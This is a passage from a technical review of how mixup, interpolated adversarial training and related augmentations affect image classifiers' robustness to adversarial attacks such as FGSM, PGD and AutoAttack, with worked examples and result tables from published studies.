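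The difference must come from the remainder, which the approximation leaves out. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, and its gradient changes abruptly where two pieces meet. The second derivative is zero inside each piece, so R₃ is zero even if the score bends sharply a short distance away. The remainder contains all of this bending. It becomes negligible as *a* approaches zero, but at α = 1 the average *a* is one third, which is far enough to cross many pieces in a large network.

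The approximation can also fail badly for a linear model. With two training points on a line, at −1 for class 0 and at 1 for class 1, the score f(x) = 10x meets every condition of the theorem. Its approximate mixup loss at α = 1 is about 0.001, but its exact mixup loss is about 0.46. The model is so confident at the two points that the loss there is almost flat, so an expansion around them misses the high loss on blends of the two.

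### The floor under the mixup loss

Even if the theorem held for the exact losses, it would be a weak guarantee, because the mixup loss can never get close to zero. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*, proved that with C equally common classes and α = 1 it is at least

(C − 1) / (2C)

With two classes, half of the pairs combine images from different classes. The best prediction for such a blend is λ for one class and 1 − λ for the other, which still gives an average loss of 0.5 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Pairs from the same class can have zero loss, so the minimum average loss over all pairs is 0.25 nats.

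A network that misclassifies an image gives the right class a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that image is at least ln 2, or 0.693. A bound of 0.25 on the average adversarial loss therefore allows an attacker to fool up to 0.25/0.693 = 36% of the images, even if the network fits the mixup labels perfectly.

The 36% figure follows only if the theorem's inequality also holds between the exact losses. The theorem concerns the approximate mixup loss, which can fall almost to zero, as it does for f(x) = 10x, but the calculation uses a floor of 0.25 that applies only to the exact loss.

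For a linear model, the exact adversarial loss is no higher than the exact mixup loss. The logistic loss is a convex function of the score, so its average over the moved images is at least the loss at their average score. When α = 1, that average score is two thirds of the original. An attacker who covers a third of the distance to the boundary reduces the score by the same amount. The score keeps its sign, however, so the attacker fools none of the images, and the limit of 36% is far too pessimistic.

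For a ReLU network, the theorem gives no inequality between the exact losses. The 36% limit would follow if the theorem's approximations were exact, but the true share could be higher. The limit would also apply only to training images perturbed within the radius ηᵢ, which may be much smaller than the usual budget.

Changing the setting does not make the guarantee much more useful. With ten classes, the floor is 0.45 and the same arithmetic gives a share of 65%, although the theorem covers only two classes. With two classes and α = 0.2, the floor falls to about 0.11 and the share to 16%, but the factor E[a] in the radius also falls, from a third to a seventh.

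Training longer to bring the mixup loss closer to its floor can also reduce test accuracy. Liu and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with mixup, without cropping or mirroring the images, for up to 1,600 passes through the data. After about 200 passes, test accuracy began to fall while the mixup loss kept improving. The same network did not show this decline under standard training. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to wrong labels. A blend of two classes may look like a third class, or may not change from one class to the other in proportion to λ, and a network that trains for long enough starts to fit these errors.

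### Directions between images and directions of attack

Mixup trains on straight line segments between images, but an attacker on CIFAR-10 can move away from a segment in 3,071 independent perpendicular directions. This is the usual geometric explanation for the failure against PGD. Verma and colleagues accepted this explanation for their own method but still saw a possible benefit. If the blends overlapped with some adversarial examples, an attacker would have to search more directions and spend more computing time. In tests by Lamb and colleagues, however, twenty gradient steps were enough for the attack to succeed.

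The explanation needs refining because mixup uses many segments at once. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 49,999 segments start from each one. Together they probably cover, at least slightly, almost every direction in which the images differ, but mixup does not treat these directions equally.

*On Mixup Regularization* (Carratino, Cissé and colleagues, 2020) works out the weighting in a parallel analysis, which describes mixup as standard training on altered images. The alteration first moves each image towards the average image, to three quarters of its original distance at α = 1. It then adds random noise that varies in the same directions as the training images, plus some extra variation along the line through the image and the average. Without that extra variation, the noise's standard deviation in any direction is about 29% of the images' standard deviation in that direction.

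The resulting penalty grows with the square of this variation. If the training images vary 100 times less in one direction than in another, the same slope adds 10,000 times less penalty in the first direction. A network can therefore have a steep slope in a direction of low variation with almost no increase in its mixup loss.

Photographs have many such directions. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so photographs vary a lot in broad patterns such as overall brightness and very little in fine patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel. Both kinds of change count equally against the attacker's budget, so raising every pixel value by 8/255 uses as much of it as raising and lowering alternate pixels by 8/255.

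Most blends also lie outside the attacker's budget. If two images differ by 0.8 in some pixel value, a blend stays within 8/255 of the first image only if it moves less than 4% of the way towards the second. At α = 1, about 8% of blends are this close to one of their two source images. The rest affect the network's behaviour near the original images only indirectly.

This geometric account is mostly inference. The expansion and the noise formula are mathematical results, and photographs in general vary little in their fine patterns. But neither Carratino and colleagues nor Verma and colleagues measured whether successful PGD perturbations against mixup networks point in directions of low variation.

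### How a single step can go wrong

An example with two variables shows how a small gradient can protect an image from FGSM and leave it open to PGD. Let u and v be the changes to two pixel values, each between −1 and 1, and let the network's margin be

g(u, v) = 0.5 − 0.1u − 0.1v + 0.9uv

The margin g is the score of the right class minus the highest score of any other class, so the network is correct when g is positive. At the original image, u and v are both zero and g is 0.5.

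The gradient there is (−0.1, −0.1), so increasing either value seems to reduce the margin slightly. FGSM increases both by the full budget and reaches (1, 1). A linear estimate of the margin at that point is 0.3, but the product term adds 0.9, so the actual margin is 1.2, which is larger than before the attack.

Suppose PGD starts instead from the random point (0.5, −0.3), where the margin is 0.345. The gradient there is (−0.37, 0.35), so the attack increases u and decreases v. With steps of 0.25, the margin falls to 0.11 and then to −0.24, which changes the prediction. The third step reaches the corner (1, −1), where the margin is −0.4.

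The same function illustrates the problem with segments. Along either axis, one of the two changes is zero, so the product term is zero and the function is a straight line with a gentle slope of −0.1. If every segment from this image to another training image ran along an axis, the blends would never reveal the product term.

An attack with many steps still fails here if it starts at the original image, because both changes remain equal and the attack moves back and forth along the diagonal near (0.11, 0.11), where the margin is still 0.49. A random start breaks this symmetry. Starting from (0.2, −0.2), even one gradient step that uses the remaining budget of 0.8 succeeds, since it ends at (1, −1).

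The R+FGSM attack makes a small random change to the input before its single gradient step. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, R+FGSM succeeded more often than plain FGSM against two adversarially trained ImageNet networks, even though the random change uses part of the total perturbation allowed.

### Evidence from trained networks

The clearest measurements of single-step attacks failing where multi-step attacks succeed come from networks trained on FGSM examples. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that a Swin Transformer trained this way had 52% accuracy under FGSM but 9.78% under 100 steps of PGD. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) found the same pattern in a CIFAR-10 network, where PGD raised the loss far more than FGSM did at a budget of 8/255. It attributes this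 to FGSM's use of a linear approximation of the loss, which had become unreliable.

These networks were trained directly against FGSM, so they could lower their training loss by bending the loss surface in a way that defeats that one attack. Mixup training doesn't involve an attack, so it doesn't create that incentive, and a similar gap in a mixup network could have a different cause.

The gap is well established for mixup. In the CIFAR-10 results of Lamb and colleagues, the wide mixup network still classified at least 66% of test images correctly under FGSM even though PGD found adversarial examples for them within the same perturbation limit. The same lower bound was 43% for the standard network. FGSM therefore often misses adversarial examples on standard networks too, and mixup makes these misses more common.

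Mixup networks are easier to attack than the two-variable example in one respect. The ten-step attack of Zhang, Cisse and colleagues defeated their mixup network almost every time without a random start, just by recomputing the gradient after each step. Real networks evidently lack the exact symmetry that stops this attack in the example.

The gradients of a mixup network are therefore useful to an attacker who recomputes them at each step, unlike those of many defences that mask gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list as a warning sign that one-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones, since this suggests that the iterative attack is stuck. Against mixup, iterative attacks succeed more often than one-step attacks.

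Zhang, Cisse and colleagues measured smaller gradients between training images after mixup, but this alone does not show that adversarial examples are further away. Halving all of a network's scores halves their gradients without changing any prediction. Mixup discourages confident predictions, so part of the measured reduction may come from smaller scores. The margin divided by the length of its gradient would be more informative, because rescaling the scores does not change this ratio.

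It is also unclear whether FGSM fails on mixup networks because it steps in a poor direction or too far in a good one. In the two-variable example, the direction is wrong, and no step along the diagonal changes the prediction. In a real network, the loss might instead rise and then fall before the step reaches the full budget. A plot of the loss along the FGSM direction would distinguish the two cases, but neither Zhang, Cisse and colleagues nor Verma and colleagues published one.

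## What does interpolated adversarial training gain, and at what cost?

Interpolated adversarial training (IAT) adds mixup to adversarial training. Lamb and colleagues, who introduced it, reported that it raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4 to 6 points and left accuracy under 20-step PGD almost unchanged. In later tests with AutoAttack on the same dataset, IAT networks were 2 to 9 points less accurate than ordinary adversarially trained networks.

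### The four steps

The idea is to combine mixup's gain in clean accuracy with the robustness of adversarial training. For each batch, the training program follows these steps:

1. Blend the clean images in pairs by mixup and compute the loss against the blended labels.
2. Attack the original, unblended images with PGD, each against its own label.
3. Blend the resulting adversarial images in pairs and compute the loss against their blended labels.
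4. Average the two losses and update the network's weights.

The total loss is therefore

L = ½ (mixup loss on clean images + mixup loss on adversarial images)

Manifold Mixup can replace ordinary mixup in steps 1 and 3. Lamb and colleagues used α = 1 for ordinary mixup and α = 2 for Manifold Mixup. Their attack in step 2 used seven iterations with a step size of 2/255 and a maximum perturbation of 8/255. As in ordinary mixup, the blending itself adds almost no computation.

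The baseline also trains on half clean and half adversarial images, but without blending them. This makes the comparison fair, because including clean images raises clean accuracy even without blending. The baseline therefore differs slightly from the method of Mądry and colleagues, who trained only on adversarial images.

### The original results

The table gives accuracies under white-box attacks with a budget of 8/255. "Adversarial" is the half-clean baseline.

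| Dataset and network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | Adversarial | 87.68% | 58.13% | 49.03% | 45.13% |
| | IAT, mixup | 93.55% | 66.17% | 50.12% | 45.11% |
| | IAT, Manifold Mixup | 93.52% | 64.82% | 49.92% | 44.82% |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet18 | Adversarial | 85.88% | 51.44% | 42.24% | 39.00% |
| | IAT, mixup | 89.88% | 59.29% | 44.57% | 38.38% |
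| | IAT, Manifold Mixup | 89.70% | 57.52% | 44.22% | 38.20% |
| SVHN, WideResNet | Adversarial | 93.86% | 70.90% | 53.03% | 46.53% |
| | IAT, mixup | 96.53% | 77.92% | 54.26% | 41.60% |
| | IAT, Manifold Mixup | 96.62% | 77.70% | 57.39% | 47.21% |
| SVHN, PreActResNet18 | Adversarial | 94.73% | 73.22% | 53.00% | 45.60% |
| | IAT, mixup | 96.37% | 76.43% | 52.31% | 45.38% |
| | IAT, Manifold Mixup | 96.39% | 75.05% | 53.38% | 45.87% |

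The wide CIFAR-10 network gives the best result. Its clean accuracy was 7.9 points lower with adversarial training than with standard training, and IAT recovered 5.9 of those points with no measurable loss of accuracy under 20-step PGD. An earlier search over network architectures had reached similar figures, with 93.2% clean accuracy and 50.1% under seven-step PGD, but it required training 9,360 networks.

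On SVHN, the wide network with ordinary mixup scored 4.9 points below the baseline under the 20-step attack, a gap about ten times the reported variation between runs. It was slightly ahead under a seven-step attack, which uses the same number of steps as training. With Manifold Mixup, the network scored 0.7 points above the baseline under the 20-step attack.

When IAT uses ordinary mixup, its lead also shrinks as the attack takes more steps. On the wide CIFAR-10 network, the lead is 8.0 points under one-step FGSM, 1.1 points under a seven-step attack and zero under a twenty-step attack. Plain mixup showed an extreme form of this pattern.

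Lamb and colleagues also varied the budget on the small CIFAR-10 network, with 20 PGD steps:

| Budget | Adversarial | IAT, mixup | IAT, Manifold Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 85.88% | 89.88% | 89.70% |
| 1/255 | 78.56% | 82.10% | 81.76% |
| 2/255 | 71.46% | 74.43% | 74.29% |
| 5/255 | 56.32% | 54.97% | 56.77% |
| 8/255 | 39.00% | 38.38% | 38.20% |
| 10/255 | 25.34% | 21.51% | 22.95% |
| 15/255 | 7.57% | 6.27% | 6.69% |

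IAT is three to four points more accurate than standard adversarial training against very small perturbations and up to four points less accurate against large ones. When IAT uses ordinary mixup, the two accuracy curves cross somewhere between 2/255 and 5/255. "Unchanged robustness" is therefore a fair description near the usual budget of 8/255, but not at every budget.

### Why it might work, and what the theorem adds

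Lamb and colleagues suggest two reasons for the higher clean accuracy. One is that mixing creates new training examples, and adversarial training seems to need more of these than standard training does. The other is that mixing makes a network discard more irrelevant detail about each image.

To test the second idea, they froze trained networks and fitted a small classifier on their internal features to 10,000 examples with random binary labels. The more detail the features retain, the easier it is to memorise the labels. The classifier reached 92% accuracy on features from a standard network, 97% after adversarial training, 64% after Manifold Mixup and 71% after IAT with Manifold Mixup. Adversarial training seems to retain more detail than standard training, and IAT much less. But the standard network has higher clean accuracy than IAT even though its features are far less compressed, so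 compression cannot be the whole explanation.

Their main theorem on robustness extends the result for plain mixup. Let δ̂ᵢ be the worst perturbation of image xᵢ within the budget. Up to the terms that a second-order expansion leaves out, they prove that

adversarial mixup loss ≥ mean of max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ηᵢ of L(xᵢ + δ̂ᵢ + δ, yᵢ)

The right-hand side is the loss after two perturbations, the usual adversarial one and then another of straight-line length up to ηᵢ. The formula for the radius ηᵢ is the same as before, except that the adversarial image replaces the clean one. Lamb and colleagues conclude that, approximately, mixing does not weaken adversarial training and may strengthen it.

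The inequality does not fully support the conclusion. Ordinary adversarial training minimises the loss at xᵢ + δ̂ᵢ directly, whereas IAT minimises an upper bound on that loss. Minimising the bound does not guarantee a lower loss than minimising the loss directly, and robustness fell with IAT in the wide SVHN network.

The theorem also assumes that PGD finds the worst perturbation and that the network classifies every adversarial training image correctly, which is much harder than fitting the clean images. It shares its other assumptions and the weaknesses of its expansion with the plain mixup theorem.

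Further theorems about accuracy on new images give a tighter upper limit on the gap between training loss and test loss if certain terms are positive, and they predict smaller network weights. In a six-layer network trained on pictures of clothing, adversarial training enlarged the weights, and IAT prevented or reduced this. That result fits the gain in clean accuracy but is not direct evidence about resistance to attacks.

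### The checks for gradient masking

Lamb and colleagues ran four checks and concluded that IAT does not suffer from gradient masking. All four test for severe masking, and none would detect a PGD attack that overestimates robust accuracy by a few points.

The transfer check used three small CIFAR-10 networks, one from adversarial training and one from each form of IAT. At 10/255, a white-box attack reduced the accuracy of the IAT network with ordinary mixup to 21.51%. Adversarial examples made using the adversarially trained network reduced it only to 51.26%, and those made using the other IAT network to 48.65%. If the network's own gradients were useless for finding adversarial examples, another network's gradients should have worked better. But the transfer attacks were so much weaker that the white-box attack could have missed adversarial examples for another tenth of the images, and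 this check would not have detected it.

With a budget of 50/255, PGD reduced every network's accuracy to 0%. This does not show that PGD finds the adversarial examples within 8/255, and neither does the unlimited attack that Verma and colleagues ran on plain mixup.

The third check raised the number of PGD steps to 1,000 at a budget of 5/255. Accuracy ended at 56.17% for adversarial training, 54.44% for IAT with ordinary mixup and 56.40% for IAT with Manifold Mixup. Almost all of the decline came in the first 20 steps, so a longer attack of the same kind would not lower accuracy much further. Between 5 and 1,000 steps, however, IAT with ordinary mixup lost 4.3 points while adversarial training lost 1.5, so IAT with ordinary mixup went from one point ahead to nearly two points behind.

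*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) found a larger decline in its own version of interpolated adversarial training. The accuracy of a wide CIFAR-10 network, 92.57% on clean images, fell from 45.01% under 10 PGD steps to 36.60% under 100 and 36.44% under 1,000. The paper's own method, which adjusts the perturbation budget for each training image, fell only from 48.53% to 46.54%. The test comes from researchers with a rival method, but it has the advantage that the network's clean accuracy is close to that of the original.

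Finally, PGD always beat FGSM. This makes it unlikely that PGD gets stuck near its starting point, though plain mixup passes the same test.

All four checks use the same loss, cross-entropy. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack instead maximises the highest wrong-class score minus the right-class score. On CIFAR-100, *AugRmixAT* (2022) reports clean accuracy of 75.79% for IAT and 61.16% for adversarial training. IAT was 1.5 points behind under 20-step PGD (24.95% against 26.48%) and 5.2 points behind under a 20-step CW attack (20.27% against 25.43%). On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, IAT was slightly ahead under PGD and 1.6 points behind under CW. PGD with cross-entropy therefore seems to overstate IAT's robustness more than that of adversarial training.

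### Results under AutoAttack

AutoAttack appeared in 2020, after the first version of the IAT paper. The expanded 2022 version still relied on FGSM and PGD, but other researchers have since run AutoAttack on IAT networks they trained themselves.

*Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (Lau, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested a small network on CIFAR-10. *Generalist* (Wang and Wang, 2023) tested a small network and a wide one, and included the half-clean baseline. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) extended those tests to a wide network on CIFAR-100. All three papers propose competing methods and use a perturbation budget of 8/255. Here, "adversarial" means training on adversarial images only.

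| Test | Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (Lau and colleagues) | Adversarial | 84.15% | 49.85% | 44.71% |
| | IAT | 86.45% | 47.88% | 41.27% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (Wang and Wang) | Adversarial | 84.32% | 48.29% | 44.37% |
| | Half clean | 87.84% | 44.51% | 40.06% |
| | IAT | 84.60% | 40.83% | 35.13% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet (Wang and Wang) | Adversarial | 87.32% | 49.01% | 46.11% |
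| | Half clean | 89.27% | 48.95% | 44.81% |
| | IAT | 87.93% | 50.55% | 43.80% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet (Wang and colleagues) | Adversarial | 57.74% | 29.07% | 25.64% |
| | Half clean | 63.75% | 26.11% | 22.98% |
| | IAT | 63.21% | 23.16% | 18.89% |

IAT has the lowest AutoAttack accuracy in every group, even on the wide CIFAR-10 network, where it has the highest accuracy of the three methods under 20-step PGD. On that network, IAT's accuracy is 6.8 points lower under AutoAttack, the stronger attack, than under PGD, compared with 4.1 points for the half-clean network and 2.9 for adversarial training.

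Part of IAT's deficit comes from the clean images rather than the mixing. On the same wide network, switching half of each batch to clean images lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 1.3 points, and IAT lowered it by a further 1.0 point. The comparison by Lau and colleagues cannot separate the two effects because it has no baseline trained on half-clean batches without mixing.

The numbers for IAT are not very stable, either. Wang and colleagues repeat most of the earlier CIFAR-10 results unchanged but give the wide IAT network 42.23% under AutoAttack, where Wang and Wang had 43.80%. (A much larger drop, from a claimed 68.70% to 36.45%, stands beside the name "Interpolation" in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022), but that appears to be a different method.)

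### Why mixing might reduce robustness

Lau and colleagues blame the order of the steps. IAT attacks each image before blending, so a blend carries the perturbation λδᵢ + (1 − λ)δⱼ, which was not chosen to fool the network on that blend. It is also weaker. Suppose both perturbations change every pixel value by 8/255, with unrelated signs. At λ = 0.7, the blend's change is still 8/255 where the signs agree but only 0.4 × 8/255 where they disagree, so the average change is 30% smaller.

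The remedy would be to blend first and then attack the blend. In their own experiments with a related attack, though, the order made almost no difference. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.59% with blending last and 47.58% with blending first. They used α = 0.1, which rarely mixes two examples substantially, so the test may have been too mild to show an effect.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Interpolation for Adversarial Training*, see a deeper conflict between adversarial training and mixup. Adversarial training teaches a network to give the same answer everywhere near an image and then switch quickly between classes, while mixup teaches it to change its answer steadily from one image to another. They argue that mixup's linear behaviour damages robustness, and name IAT as one of the methods affected.

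The conflict is probably small along the lines between images, because an attack budget of 8/255 is too small to change a perfectly linear network's answer there. Any damage would have to come from other directions, where a steady slope leaves less margin for an attack to overcome. Chen and colleagues also found that a form of mixup that attacks the blended images improved accuracy under 20-step PGD, despite making the network more linear. If the added linearity did any harm in that experiment, another effect outweighed it.

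### A better trade-off, or another point on the same one?

Developers can already trade robust accuracy for clean accuracy in adversarial training by adding more clean images to each batch or reducing the weight of the penalty in TRADES. IAT improves the trade-off only if it is more robust than these simpler methods when they are tuned to the same clean accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) had this problem when comparing IAT with two other methods, and called the three "incomparable" because each makes a different trade-off.

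In the original CIFAR-10 results, IAT raised the wide network's clean accuracy by 5.9 points without lowering its accuracy under PGD. Under AutoAttack, though, IAT would probably be less robust than the half-clean baseline. If AutoAttack lowered each network's accuracy by as much as it did in Wang and Wang's tests, the tie at 45.1% under PGD would become about 38% for IAT and 41% for the baseline. This estimate is rough because the networks and the training differed.

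In every AutoAttack comparison at nearly equal clean accuracy, IAT is less robust than the alternative. In Wang and Wang's small CIFAR-10 network, IAT is within 0.3 points of adversarial training on clean images but 9.2 points worse under attack. In the wide network, TRADES with a low penalty weight has 87.20% clean accuracy, close to IAT's 87.93%, and its 49.81% accuracy under AutoAttack is six points higher than IAT's. On CIFAR-100, IAT is 4.1 points less robust than the half-clean network, which also has slightly higher clean accuracy.

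But these networks hardly show the gain in clean accuracy that IAT is supposed to bring. The wide network has 87.93% clean accuracy, compared with 93.55% for Lamb and colleagues, and mixing lowered its clean accuracy relative to the half-clean baseline. Wang and Wang trained for 120 passes through the data instead of 200, and even their undefended wide network reached only 93.30%, so their training settings may not suit IAT. None of the three AutoAttack evaluations includes an IAT network with clean accuracy near the original result on CIFAR-10.

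At higher clean accuracy, there is weak evidence that IAT does better than TRADES. Wang and Wang tuned TRADES on ResNet-18 to 89.91% clean accuracy and 34.25% accuracy under 100-step PGD. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* reports 89.47% and 38.42% for a ResNet-18 trained with IAT. However, the robust accuracy of TRADES falls steeply in this range, and interpolating between its two nearest settings gives about 36.7% at the IAT network's clean accuracy. This reduces IAT's lead to under two points, and the two results come from different laboratories.

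*Instance adaptive adversarial training* reports the opposite result for its wide network. IAT's clean accuracy was 1.9 points higher than the rival method's, but its accuracy under 1,000-step PGD was 10.1 points lower.

IAT seems more robust than adversarial training to some attacks that neither method trains on. When Lau and colleagues tested elastic distortions of images, the IAT network kept 59.09% accuracy, compared with 45.16% for adversarial training. Wang and colleagues used AutoAttack with a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean (L2) size. On the wide CIFAR-10 network, they measured 59.66% accuracy for IAT and 53.97% for adversarial training. On the small network, IAT did worse, with 51.39% compared with 56.99% for adversarial training.

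At the usual per-pixel budget of 8/255, the evidence suggests that IAT mostly moves along the existing trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, and that evaluations with PGD understated how much robustness it loses. A direct test would be to tune half-clean adversarial training and TRADES to about 93.5% clean accuracy on the original wide network, then run AutoAttack on both and on IAT.

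## When does mixing help adversarial training under strong attacks?

Mixing helps most clearly when the developer also averages the network's weights over the course of training. With this averaging, CutMix (which pastes a patch of one image into another) raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under strong attacks by about three points, and ordinary mixup raised it by about one. Other methods search for the worst blend of two images, or blend an image towards its own adversarial example. Their gains look larger under PGD but shrink under other attacks.

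### Robust overfitting

In standard training, a network usually keeps or improves its test accuracy when training continues long after it has fitted the training images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training behaves differently. Their wide CIFAR-10 network reached 56.8% test accuracy under ten-step PGD at a budget of 8/255 soon after the 100th pass through the data, when the learning rate dropped. By the end of training, this accuracy had fallen to 48.6%, although accuracy on adversarial versions of the training images was still rising.

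Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting, and also found it on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Robust accuracy fell most on ImageNet, where further training of a published robust network lowered it from 37.3% to 14.5% at 4/255.

Their remedy was early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that does best under attack on a small set of held-out images. It worked as well as much more elaborate methods. Under the same attack, plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 56.8% accuracy, against 55.0% for the published TRADES network. A new method can therefore look good only because it overfits less than a baseline that trained for too long.

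Rice and colleagues then tested whether methods that reduce ordinary overfitting could replace early stopping. They used a small network, PreActResNet18, on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD. In the table, "final" is the average accuracy over the last five passes or, for early stopping, the accuracy of the chosen version. "Best" is the highest accuracy at any point in training.

| Method | Clean, final | PGD, final | PGD, best |
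|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 81.8% | 53.1% | 53.3% |
| Cutout (blanking out a square patch) | 83.2% | 51.2% | 53.3% |
| Mixup | 76.7% | 50.9% | 53.7% |
| 500,000 extra images with guessed labels | 77.0% | 52.9% | 59.8% |

With each method at its best setting (α = 1.4 for mixup), mixup reduced robust overfitting but did not clearly beat early stopping. Its best robust accuracy was only 0.4 points higher, and its final clean accuracy was five points lower. According to Rice and colleagues, weak mixing left the overfitting in place and strong mixing kept the network from fitting the data well enough. Only the extra images gave a clear gain on top of early stopping.

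### What weight averaging changes

A year later, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, obtained a clear gain from the same kinds of augmentation by adding weight averaging. The training program keeps a second set of weights θ′ and moves it slightly towards the current weights θ after every update:

θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ

With τ = 0.999, about 63% of the average comes from the last 1,000 updates, or roughly ten passes through CIFAR-10 at the batch size used. Training updates θ as usual, and the developer tests with θ′.

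The averaged network works somewhat like a vote among recent versions of the network. A vote helps if the versions are about equally good but make different mistakes. During robust overfitting, each new version is worse than the last, which makes the average worse too. Mixup and CutMix keep robust accuracy steady late in training, so the versions being averaged are still good.

Rebuffi and colleagues checked this by comparing three versions from a single CutMix run. All three had about the same robust accuracy, but of the 10,000 test images, each version failed on an average of 888 that both of the others got right. Averaging weights is equivalent to averaging predictions only if the network's output changes linearly between versions, which they assumed, but their tests with different values of τ support the account. With CutMix, a longer memory always helped. With random crops alone, the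 best τ was 0.9925, a memory of only about 130 updates, and longer averages included too many overfitted versions.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a wide network with 36 million weights, trained with TRADES. The attack combines AutoAttack with MultiTargeted, a PGD attack that targets wrong classes one at a time.

| Augmentation | Without weight averaging | With weight averaging |
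|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27% | 49.74% |
| Random crops | 53.66% | 54.44% |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.50% |

Without weight averaging, CutMix did slightly worse than random crops, which agrees with Rice and colleagues. (The 52.5% for a single CutMix network is the 56.35% reported for two networks voting together, minus the reported gain of 3.82 points.) Weight averaging added about five points to CutMix and less than one to random crops.

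Ordinary mixup gained much less. With weight averaging, it beat random crops by 0.91 points according to the main text, or by 1.18 points using the appendix's figure of 55.62%.

The main result is for a much larger network, with 267 million weights. Trained with CutMix and weight averaging, it had 60.07% accuracy under AutoAttack, 2.87 points above the previous best of 57.20% for networks trained without external images. Clean accuracy rose from 85.29% to 87.25%. The previous best network already used weight averaging, so the gain comes from adding CutMix.

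This is better evidence than the PGD results for plain mixup or IAT. Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, found no adversarial examples that the gradient attacks had missed. In a test with up to 1,000 PGD steps, accuracy stopped falling after about 50 steps.

The gain depends on the network and the data. With ResNet-18, CutMix raised robust accuracy by 1.8 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.6. On SVHN, it raised robust accuracy by only half a point, probably because the photographs often contain several digits and a pasted patch can add or hide one. On CIFAR-100, the largest network gained 2.4 points under AutoAttack and 4.9 points on clean images.

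### Why patches did better than blends

CutMix can use more mixing than mixup. Rebuffi and colleagues found that mixup's robust accuracy kept falling as α rose, and that with weight averaging it did best at α = 0.2, where most blends are close to one of the original images. Weaker mixing still allows robust overfitting, and stronger mixing makes the network underfit. CutMix with fixed-size patches worked best when the patches were large, about 20 pixels wide in a 32-pixel-wide image.

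Their explanation is that blending destroys low-level features such as local textures, while a pasted patch leaves these features intact inside and outside its border. They also trained networks with other changes to the images, one at a time. Inverting the colours lowered robust accuracy by 5 to 7 points relative to the typical change, and reducing the number of colour levels lowered it by up to 4. These two changes also disturb low-level features, but they differ from blending in many ways, so the results support the explanation only indirectly.

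A rough calculation suggests why blending is particularly harmful in adversarial training. An attacker who can change every pixel value by up to 8/255 can erase a contrast of up to 16/255 between two neighbouring areas by darkening one and brightening the other. An equal blend of two images halves every contrast in each of them, so the same attacker can erase details that had a contrast of up to 32/255 in the original. The network therefore has to solve a harder problem in training than it will face at test time. CutMix removes part of an image but leaves the contrast of the rest unchanged.

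### Blending before or after the attack

Rebuffi and colleagues applied each augmentation before the attack. They found this significantly better than applying it afterwards, because cutting and pasting destroys part of an existing perturbation. IAT mixes examples after the attack.

Two studies compare the orders for mixup on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Bunk, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification*, trained ResNet-18 networks and tested them with a faster version of AutoAttack, which gave almost the same result as the full version on their best network. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, trained ResNet-20, which is much smaller than ResNet-18 despite its name, and tested it with 20-step PGD and CW attacks.

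| Network | Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | CW, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (Bunk and colleagues) | No mixing | 83.3% | 50.2% | – | 47.3% |
| | Blend, then attack | 78.5% | 52.1% | – | 47.1% |
| | Attack, then blend | 82.5% | 49.9% | – | 46.6% |
| ResNet-20 (Huang and colleagues) | No mixing | 74.91% | 42.13% | 40.64% | – |
| | Blend, then attack | 62.66% | 40.89% | 46.29% | – |
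| | Attack, then blend | 73.98% | 39.87% | 40.31% | – |

Blending first gives more robust networks in both studies, but it lowers clean accuracy by four points in one and eleven in the other. Neither order clearly beats training without mixing. With ResNet-18, blending first was 1.9 points more accurate than no mixing under PGD and 0.2 points less accurate under AutoAttack. With ResNet-20, it was less accurate under PGD and much more accurate under CW. An attacker can choose the more effective attack for each network, which leaves blending first with at most 40.89% accuracy, compared with 40.64% without mixing.

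Huang and colleagues explain their results with Fourier analysis, which splits an image into broad patterns (low frequencies) and fine ones (high frequencies). Most of the energy of the PGD perturbations against their adversarially trained network was in the low frequencies, and the network relied mainly on low frequencies too. When they removed all but the lowest frequencies from the images, clean accuracy fell only from 76.67% to 74.18%, and accuracy under PGD rose from 43.12% to 46.12%. They argue that mixup and CutMix don't help because they do nothing to encourage the network to learn low-frequency patterns.

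This account does not easily explain the clear gain that Rebuffi and colleagues obtained from CutMix with larger networks and weight averaging. Some of the attack figures are also odd. Removing only the highest frequencies raised accuracy under CW from 39.78% to 61.06%, but under PGD by less than a point. A jump that large suggests that the CW attack did not account for the filter. The measurements also do not show whether attacks on plain mixup networks use fine patterns, because Huang and colleagues studied perturbations against a network that already resisted PGD.

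### Running the attack through the blend

Bunk and colleagues proposed a third option, adversarially optimised mixup. It makes the blend part of the attack:

x′ = λ(xᵢ + δᵢ) + (1 − λ)(xⱼ + δⱼ)

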